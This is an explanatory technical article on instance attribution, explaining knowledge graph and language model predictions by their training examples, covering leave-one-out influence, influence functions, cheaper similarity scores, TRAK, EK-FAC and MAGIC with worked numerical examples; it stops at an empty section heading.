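# Explaining knowledge graph and language model predictions by their training examples

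## Explaining a prediction by the training examples behind it

Instance attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine learning model by identifying the training examples that most affected it. The explanation is a ranked list of examples, with a score for each. Researchers who study language models more often call it training data attribution, and both names cover many methods of computing the scores. These methods are post-hoc, meaning they apply after training, to models that were not designed to produce explanations.

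A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and a model trained on one can complete (France, located in, ?) with Europe. A language model gets the same question as an unfinished sentence, "France is located in", and continues it with "Europe". An example-based explanation of the graph model's prediction is a handful of other triples. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) suggests that adding (France, neighbor of, Germany) and (France, neighbor of, Italy) to a graph without them could raise the score of Europe. If a graph already contains these triples, one would expect to find them or similar ones in the explanation. For the language model, the explanation would list passages of text, perhaps an encyclopedia entry on France and a news report on a European summit in Paris.

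Those lists are invented, but real ones look similar. In *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020) looked for the training triple behind a model's prediction that Lycoming County, Pennsylvania, has the US dollar as its currency. Their method returned the triple that gives the same currency for Delaware County, also in Pennsylvania.

### How the graph model makes its prediction

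The subjects and objects in a knowledge graph, such as people, places, drugs and films, are called entities. Freebase, a large general-purpose graph, has hundreds of millions of triples, but many graphs like it are still missing facts. Predicting the missing triples is called knowledge graph completion, or link prediction.

Most systems for this task are embedding models. An embedding model learns a vector, a list of numbers, for every entity and every relation, and a scoring function combines the three vectors of a triple into a single number that should be high for plausible triples. One of the simplest scoring functions is DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*:

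$$\phi(s,r,o)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} s_i\,r_i\,o_i$$

Here $s_i$, $r_i$ and $o_i$ are the $i$-th numbers in the vectors of the subject, the relation and the object, and $h$ is the length of the vectors (100 in the original experiments). Suppose $h$ is 2, and training has produced (1, 2) for France, (0.5, 1) for "located in", (2, 1) for Europe and (2, −1) for Asia. Then Europe scores 1 × 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3 and Asia scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model predicts Europe.

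Multiplication ignores order, so (Europe, located in, France) also scores 3. DistMult treats every relation as if it ran both ways, which *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls "clearly unrealistic". Yang and colleagues knew of this limitation but found that the model still beat more elaborate ones on Freebase data. DistMult is still a standard model for testing explanation methods.

Training begins with arbitrary vectors and adjusts them until the triples in the graph score higher than corrupted copies, in which another entity replaces the subject or object. Lawrence and colleagues use a common variant that first turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each candidate's score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all candidates. If Europe and Asia were the only candidates, Europe would get a probability of about 98%.

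To measure how good such a model is, researchers hold some triples back from training, hide the object of each, and have the model score every entity as a possible answer. The rank of the correct answer is one plus the number of wrong answers that score higher. Other correct answers are ignored, because a query such as (France, neighbor of, ?) has several. Papers in this literature often summarize the ranks in two ways. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Hits@k is the share of correct answers that rank among the top k, although some papers, including that of Lonardi and colleagues, report the count. In the 2014 experiments, DistMult reached an MRR of 0.35 and a Hits@10 of 57.7% on FB15k, a subset of Freebase. Later teams improved on these results with the same scoring function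 by changing how they trained the model.

MRR and Hits@10 can both mislead when researchers use them to grade explanations. Lonardi and colleagues imagine two predictions that both start at rank 2, for an MRR of 0.5, and three explanation methods, each tested by deleting the triples it selects and retraining the model. The ranks become 2 and 8 with the first method (an MRR of 0.31), 3 and 3 with the second (0.33), and 2 and 4 with the third (0.38). The second and third methods each move the ranks by two places in total, but the second lowers the MRR more and so looks better, because MRR gives more weight to changes near the top of the list. Hits@10 would stay the same in all three cases.

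### How the language model makes its prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the training loss on a passage is the average over its tokens. In "France is located in Europe", the loss on "Europe" is 0.22 if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1.

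The gradient of the loss contains, for each adjustable number (parameter) in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a few examples and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Embedding models learn in the same way, but from triples instead of passages, so the same ideas about attribution apply to both kinds of model. However, a triple mainly changes the vectors of its own subject, relation and object, whereas a passage can change parameters that the language model uses for everything, and this difference has practical consequences.

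Both kinds of model can be tested on the same facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned triples into sentences with a missing word, using one template per relation, and measured how highly a language model ranked the right word within a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000. They took the idea of ranking from graph completion. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) quotes the template that fits the French example, "X is located in Y", with Y hidden.

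Language models are usually pretrained on a very large body of text and then fine-tuned on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. Many attribution experiments cover only the fine-tuning examples. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, for instance, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of sentences and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then scored the fine-tuning examples. Explanations produced this way cannot include a pretraining document, even when the model learned most of what it needed for its answer during pretraining.

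### Influence as the difference between two models

"Most affected" needs a definition, and the usual one is counterfactual. Train the model on the full training set $D$; train it again on the same set without one example $z$; compare the two models on the prediction $q$ that needs explaining. The influence of $z$ on $q$ is

$$I(z,q)=f(\theta_{D};\,q)-f(\theta_{D\setminus\{z\}};\,q)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters at the end of training and $f$ for whatever one wants to explain, such as the probability of "Europe" or its DistMult score. If the probability is 0.80 with a given document in the training set and 0.65 without it, the document's influence is 0.15. Influence can be negative too, when the model would have been more confident without the example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) records several pairs of names for the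 two cases, among them proponents and opponents. This leave-one-out definition is the standard against which researchers judge cheaper scores.

Training involves chance, in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data can differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network whose outputs varied so much from run to run that removing a single example made almost no visible difference. The effect of single examples emerged only in averages over a very large number of runs. An example's influence is therefore better understood as the average difference its removal makes over many runs than as the difference between one model trained with it and one trained without it.

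Redundancy is the more serious difficulty. Dozens of articles may state that France is in Europe, and a model trained without one of them will still learn the fact from the rest. Each article therefore has almost no influence, although together they are the reason for the prediction. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the general point that leaving an example out removes only the information that no other example shares. The natural remedy is to remove examples in groups, though someone must then choose the groups. Graph researchers already use group explanations of two kinds, "necessary" ones, which are small sets of triples whose removal worsens the prediction, and "sufficient" ones, which are small sets that are enough to produce it.

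### What exact influence would cost

Computing influence exactly requires retraining the model once for every training example. Lawrence and colleagues estimate how long this would take for FB15K-237, a widely used graph with about 270,000 training triples. One training run took them about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and they give the total for explaining one prediction as "over 2 months". That is a large understatement, because 270,000 runs of 15 minutes take 67,500 hours, or about 7.7 years.

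A well-equipped laboratory could divide the retraining among a thousand processors and finish in three days. It could also reuse the retrained models to explain other predictions, because the retraining does not depend on the prediction being explained. So for a small graph model, the retraining is feasible but takes a lot of computation. Testing groups of triples would take far more, since the same graph has some 36 billion pairs of training triples, even without repeating runs to average out chance.

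For language models of any realistic size, retraining to measure the effect of removing even a single example is infeasible. *LoRIF* (2026) includes a leave-one-out check on GPT2-small, a tiny model by present standards, with only 1,024 training sequences. Removing 50 of those sequences one at a time, and repeating everything with 50 random seeds, took 2,550 training runs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch intractable in most practical settings and reports it for four test samples. In practice, researchers therefore estimate the effect. The best-known estimates are influence functions, which use gradients to predict the effect of a removal without retraining. Simpler scores measure how similar a training example is to the prediction.

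### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A more familiar style of explanation highlights parts of the input, such as the words in a review that made a classifier call it negative. Pezeshkpour and colleagues object that highlighting leaves out the training data, a key basis for the model's behavior. Their objection is strong in the French example, where the graph model's whole input is "France" and "located in", and highlighting either one would explain almost nothing. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* that training examples have a drawback too, since a training document may be long and the model may have depended on only a few words of it.

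Either style of explanation can persuade people without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. A document that states that France is in Europe is a very plausible explanation for the language model's answer, but it may have had no measurable effect on that answer. Conversely, a triple about an unrelated country is a less plausible explanation, but it may have shifted the vector for "located in" more than any triple about France did.

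Real examples show how easily plausibility slips in. For the prediction that Bandai belongs to the video game industry, the method of Lawrence and colleagues returned the triple that places Midway Games there. They account for this by noting that Namco, to which Bandai belongs, once relied on companies such as Midway to publish its games abroad. Perhaps the model did pick up some trace of that connection. But a knowledgeable reader could tell a story of this kind about almost any two game companies, and the story is no evidence about the model. (Their evidence for faithfulness is separate, and rests on retraining.)

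Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. They doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

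Checking highlights takes little compute, because one only has to delete the highlighted words and run the model again. Checking a list of training examples in the same way takes much more, because one has to delete the examples and retrain the model. There is also some disagreement about what the list should be faithful to. Zhang and colleagues call scores faithful only if they are computed from the final model alone, and doubt scores that use versions saved earlier in training. Leave-one-out influence doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it compares the outcomes of two training runs without examining the computation inside either model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

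Researchers evaluate example-based explanations using six kinds of evidence. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, usually an upper limit on the error of the estimate under stated conditions. In remove-and-retrain tests, researchers delete the examples an explanation lists, retrain the model and measure how far its score for the prediction falls. Other tests compare the rankings that different methods produce for the same prediction, since methods that disagree sharply cannot all be right. Fact-tracing benchmarks, such as the one in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), score a method by whether it retrieves the training documents that state a given fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models on invented facts, so that only documents known in advance can have taught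 the model the answer. Studies with people measure whether explanations are convincing or useful, which tests their plausibility but not their faithfulness.

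## How influence on a prediction is estimated without retraining

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points that strongly affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. Many later methods approximate the paper's formula or omit parts of it to save computation.

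### Deriving the formula

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$. Training on $n$ examples finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss, $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Deleting an example is an abrupt change, and calculus works with gradual ones, so Koh and Liang give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and consider the parameters that training would then find:

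$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels $z$ entirely and amounts to deleting it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must be zero as well. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon=0$ gives

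$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0
\qquad\text{and so}\qquad
\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, with one row and one column for each parameter. It describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change.

The last step goes from the parameters to the prediction $q$ that needs explaining. By the chain rule, the loss on $q$ changes at the rate $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}$. Multiplying by $-1/n$, the change in weight that deletes $z$, gives the estimate:

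$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the loss on $q$ would rise without $z$, so $z$ helped the prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same sign convention for text classifiers, so removing an example with a positive score should make the model less confident.

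The rightmost factor in the formula, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, is the pull of the example on the parameters. The pull is strong when the model fits the example badly, which is why outliers and mislabeled examples often get large scores. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters. This change is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the loss on $q$ then converts the parameter change into a change in that loss.

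Including the Hessian can change the explanation a great deal. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model classify a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. This was an artifact of pixel values never being negative. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful images were 7s too.

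### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-z)^2$ on a number $z$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=3$. The loss on a test value of 2 is $\frac{1}{2}(3-2)^2=0.5$.

The gradient of the loss on a training number $z$ is $3-z$, the gradient on the test value is 1, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so $H=1$. The estimated effect of removing $z$ is therefore $(3-z)/3$. Retraining is easy here because it only requires averaging the two remaining numbers.

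| Number removed | New mean | True change in test loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1.5 | +0.667 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +0.625 | +0.333 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.375 | −1 |

The estimates have the right signs and rank the three numbers correctly from most helpful to most harmful. But they give 6 the largest effect in either direction, when removing it has the smallest.

Two approximations cause the errors. Removing a number $z$ moves the mean by $(3-z)/2$, but the formula gives $(3-z)/3$ because it still uses the curvature of all three examples. The formula also treats the test loss as a straight line, which can't capture a fall followed by a rise. Removing 6 moves the mean from 3 past the test value to 1.5, so the loss falls to zero and then rises to 0.125.

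With three examples, each removal takes away a third of the data, which is a large change to extrapolate. With 100 copies of each number, the estimates are much closer. Removing a single 6 changes the loss by −0.00998 (estimated −0.01000), and removing a single 1 changes it by +0.00671 (estimated +0.00667). The order by absolute size is now correct too. Large errors can return when a group is removed, because the usual estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates. For removing both 1 and 2 from the original three numbers, that sum is +1, while the true change is +7.5.

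### Avoiding the full Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing it for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. Koh and Liang avoid both steps by computing only the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$, which is all the formula needs. They compute this vector once per prediction, then score each training example by taking the dot product of the vector and the example's gradient.

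Their tool is the Hessian-vector product. For any vector $v$, the product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. For a single example, software can compute it in about the time of an ordinary gradient, without ever writing out $H$. Repeated products then lead to the inverse. One scheme starts from $x_0=v$ and repeats

$$x_{j}=v+(I-H)\,x_{j-1}$$

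where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $H$ is just the number 0.5 and $v$ is 1, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on toward 2, which is indeed 1/0.5. (The scheme converges only if the curvature is not too large, so practitioners scale the loss down first.) In the version known as LiSSA, each step uses the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example in place of the full $H$. On a digit classifier with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repeats of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were images.

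The inverse does not exist if the loss is completely flat in some direction, and if the loss curves downward in some direction, the formula no longer describes a minimum. The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$ for a small positive $\lambda$. In the three-number example, $\lambda=1$ would halve all the estimates. With many parameters, damping shrinks movement along flat directions much more than along sharply curved ones, so it can reorder the list. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) apply the same method to knowledge graph triples in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, and tune $\lambda$ until all the curvatures are positive.

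Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but omits the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. For commonly used losses, this matrix never has negative curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it with damping.

### Cheaper scores

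**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian altogether and scores an example by

$$\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The dot product of the gradients requires one gradient per example and assumes, in effect, that the loss curves equally in all directions. For the three numbers it gives 2, 1 and −3, the same order as the influence function, because a model with one parameter has only one curvature. A common variant, the cosine, divides out the lengths of the two gradients. Here it would give 1, 1 and −1, losing the difference between removing 1 and removing 2. Dividing out the lengths can still be worthwhile in language models, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that without it the same few high-loss examples ranked highest for many different predictions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026)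 also studies a version that rescales the gradients as Adam, a common training algorithm, does.

**TracIn**, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up gradient similarities over the course of training. A training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which lowers the loss on $q$ by roughly $\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Summing over saved versions of the model $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, called checkpoints, gives

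$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla L(q,\theta_k)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

This costs $K$ times as much as gradient similarity, and someone must have kept the checkpoints. It assumes that the steps are small and that the checkpoints represent the training between them. TracIn needs neither convexity nor a finished training run. But it credits an example with the improvement at the moment of each step, and takes no account of whether later steps on other examples would have produced the same improvement anyway. (Gradient rollback, the graph method of Lawrence and colleagues, also relies on a record of training updates.)

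**Representation similarity** compares the model's internal vectors for the two examples, $f_z$ and $f_q$, by their dot product, cosine or distance, without using gradients. In a language model, the vector is often the last layer's output at the final token. In DistMult, Bhardwaj and colleagues multiply the subject, relation and object vectors entry by entry and use the products before they are summed, so the triple (France, located in, Europe) from the earlier example, which scored 3, has the vector (1, 2). The assumption is that the model learned its answer from examples it represents in a similar way, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed.

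**Representer points**, from Yeh and colleagues in 2018, have a firmer mathematical basis but cover only the last layer. Suppose that layer computes the output $w^\top f_q$, and that training minimized the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on its weights. Setting the gradient to zero shows that $w$ is a weighted sum of the training vectors, and therefore

$$w^\top f_q=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,f_i^\top f_q,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial (w^\top f_i)}$$

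Each training example contributes one term, and the terms add up exactly to the output. Computing them requires only the vectors $f_i$ and one derivative per example. However, the decomposition treats the vectors as fixed, although the training examples shaped them too. Deleting an example and retraining would not only remove one term from the sum but also change every $f_i$.

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes on a 2015 graphics card to compute influence functions for one test sentence over the top five layers of BERT. Using only the last layer took under a hundredth of a second, and representation similarity took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For all 1,821 test sentences, they estimated that the five-layer version would take six days and similarity would take 0.2 seconds.

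### TRAK and EK-FAC

TRAK and EK-FAC, both from 2023 in their attribution form, keep an estimate of curvature but make it small enough to handle. TRAK shortens the gradients. It multiplies each one by the same random matrix $P$, which turns millions of numbers into a much shorter vector while roughly preserving dot products. In outline, its score is

$$(P\,g_q)^\top\,\tilde G^{-1}\,(P\,g_z)$$

where $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the gradients and $\tilde G$ is a Gauss-Newton matrix built from the shortened training gradients. (The actual gradients are those of the log-odds of the correct answer, with a correction factor afterward.) TRAK averages over $k$ models or checkpoints, and so requires $k(N+n)$ gradients for $N$ training examples and $n$ predictions. With ten models, 50,000 examples and 1,000 predictions, that is 510,000 gradients. The method assumes that the projection preserves what matters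 in the gradients, and that the model behaves almost linearly near its final parameters.

EK-FAC keeps the full gradients and simplifies the matrix instead. It first ignores interactions between layers, so that the influence of an example becomes a sum over layers, each with its own smaller matrix $H_\ell$:

$$\sum_\ell \nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(q)^\top H_\ell^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(z),\qquad H_\ell\approx A_\ell\otimes S_\ell$$

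Here $A_\ell$ summarizes how the layer's inputs vary together, $S_\ell$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs, and $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $H_\ell$ would have a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million between them. EK-FAC then corrects the sizes of the curvatures this approximation produces. It assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients vary roughly independently, and that layers do not interact. As with TRAK, most of the computation is fixed and does not grow much with the number of predictions.

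### What the theory guarantees

The derivation of the influence function requires that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Under these conditions the derivative is exact, and the only error comes from extrapolating it to estimate the effect of deleting a training example entirely.

The estimates work well for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which meets the conditions. On a ten-digit version of the handwriting task, Koh and Liang compared predicted and actual changes in test loss for the 500 most influential images, and the two matched closely. They also constructed an example in which influence functions helped with debugging. From the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed most of the children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The resulting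 model misclassified many children. For one such error, each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times the estimated influence of any other patient, whereas the learned weight on the "child" feature did not stand out.

The requirement that the loss be differentiable is fairly easy to work around. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, another simple classifier, has a kink, and influence functions computed directly from it overestimated the effects. When Koh and Liang used a slightly smoothed version of the loss for the influence calculation only, the correlation between estimated and actual changes rose to 0.95.

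Convexity is a harder requirement, which even DistMult cannot satisfy. Each of its scores multiplies two entity vectors together, so reversing the sign of, for example, the first number in every entity vector leaves all the scores unchanged. Any good set of parameters therefore has equally good mirror images, and the loss has no single lowest point. Neural networks have far more ways to change their parameters without changing their outputs, and their developers usually stop training before it has fully converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that under these conditions the Hessian is singular or indefinite and the classical formula is undefined.

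Koh and Liang had some evidence that damping was enough to make the method work. In a convolutional network that had not converged, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, they tested only the 100 most influential images, and after each deletion they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch. Later researchers found much worse agreement in larger networks, and some concluded that influence functions were fragile in deep learning.

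### A different question from leave-one-out retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered another diagnosis. They split the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* arises because the formula describes small movements around the existing parameters, while retraining from scratch may end up at a different solution altogether.
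- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the existing parameters.
- The *non-convergence gap* appears when training stopped early. Suppose the three-number model had stopped at 2.5. Continuing without the 2 would take it to 3.5, but half of that movement would have happened with the 2 still there.
- *Linearization error* is the straight-line extrapolation from the worked example.
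- *Solver error* comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

The gaps in this list differ from the errors in kind. A better algorithm could reduce linearization and solver error. The three gaps, by contrast, would remain even with perfect computation, because they reflect a difference in what one is trying to compute. Bae and colleagues therefore define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the parameters where training stopped, it is the solution of

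$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

$D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ differs from its output at $\theta^s$. The middle term favors a higher loss on $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. The PBRF is therefore the model obtained by making the existing model worse at $z$ while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. Without damping, this gives exactly the same result as retraining for the mean of 1, 2 and 6, but in a neural network the two results can differ greatly.

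Bae and colleagues tested influence estimates on several networks by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retraining. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated influence and the actual change in test loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the examples in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

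| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations based on twenty deletions are noisy, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be noise. In a small two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap contributed most to the disagreement. Changing the settings often reduced one part of the disagreement but increased another. For instance, more damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

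Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, and that the PBRF can replace retraining as the standard for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled data. This defense is reasonable for data cleaning but weaker for explaining predictions. Suppose an influence function ranks an encyclopedia entry first for the answer "Europe". Under the PBRF interpretation, this means that forcing the model to do slightly worse on that entry would damage the answer more than doing the same with any other document. But the ranking may not indicate whether a model trained without the entry would still answer "Europe".

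Later work has largely agreed with this explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions.

### Better curvature estimates

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong et al., 2025) tested whether a more accurate Hessian improves influence scores in neural networks, where the formula's assumptions can fail. It also separated the approximation into steps to see which ones lose the most accuracy. In a controlled classification setting, better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better scores, which supports researchers' work on methods such as EK-FAC. But a better Hessian mainly reduces the solver error, and leaves the gaps that Bae and colleagues found to be larger.

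### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption of a minimum by differentiating the training procedure itself. Give each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and let $f(w)$ be the test loss after training with those weights. Training is a sequence of steps, and each step computes a new state $s_{t+1}$ (the parameters and whatever else the training algorithm keeps track of) from the old state and the weighted gradients of a few examples. The chain rule then gives the exact derivative:

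$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w}$$

The second factor covers only the direct effect of the weights on step $t$. The first measures how that effect changes the test loss through all the later steps, so MAGIC, unlike TracIn, accounts for how a change at one step alters the rest of training. The computation runs backward from the last step to the first. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm recomputes many of them, for a total of about $T+T\log T$ training steps.

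To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained on the rest, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses, called the linear datamodeling score. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

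The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so a prediction concerns one specific training run. Methods such as TRAK aim to predict the average over many runs, which is easier. Still, fixing the run suits a reader who wants an explanation of a particular model, and averaging MAGIC's results over several runs would address the average case too.

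Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tested MAGIC again, using 300 retrained models for each fraction of data removed. With 1% removed, MAGIC scored 0.91 on the image classifier and 0.995 on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. With 5% removed, the image score fell to 0.78, while the language score was 0.996. Ilyas co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

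One would expect a decline with larger removals, because MAGIC computes the derivative exactly but still extrapolates along a straight line. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, it would give the same estimates as the ordinary influence function and also rank 6 as the most influential. The scores also describe random removals of many examples at once, while an explanation usually lists only a few. A high correlation over random subsets does not by itself show that the few top-ranked examples are the right ones.

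MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the weights change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom often avoid this problem by starting the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Running MAGIC also requires the full training data and the ability to reproduce the training run, so outsiders cannot use it to study most commercial language models.

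The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that each prediction needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single prediction on the small image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC were still 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But their running time stays roughly constant as predictions are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so MAGIC would lose its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 predictions.

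Chen and colleagues tried to share backward passes between predictions. One pass can handle a weighted combination of many predictions as easily as a single one, and their method, SPELL, estimates each prediction's influence scores from a limited number of well-chosen combinations. With 50 passes for 500 predictions, SPELL scored 0.34 on the image classifier and 0.39 on the language model, less than two-fifths of MAGIC's accuracy. With 100 passes, it scored 0.45 and 0.55. These results beat the other shortcuts they tried.

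## Influence estimates for knowledge graph embeddings

Influence is more local in a graph model than in a language model. The DistMult score of (France, located in, Europe) depends only on the vectors for France, "located in" and Europe, so its gradient is zero for every other vector. A training step that raises this score therefore changes three vectors out of thousands.

Researchers use this locality to narrow the search for an explanation. For example, Lawrence and colleagues score only the training triples that share an entity or the relation with the prediction. On FB15K-237, this leaves an average of about 5,500 candidates, or 2% of the training set.

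Training on a triple often changes more than three vectors. It also lowers the scores of corrupted copies such as (France, located in, Asia), which moves the vector for Asia. Lawrence and colleagues ignore this part of the loss because it is about the same for every triple on average. Some graph models also have parameters that all triples share. ConvE, for example, passes the subject and relation vectors through a small neural network, and every training triple adjusts the network's weights.

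### Where each method searches

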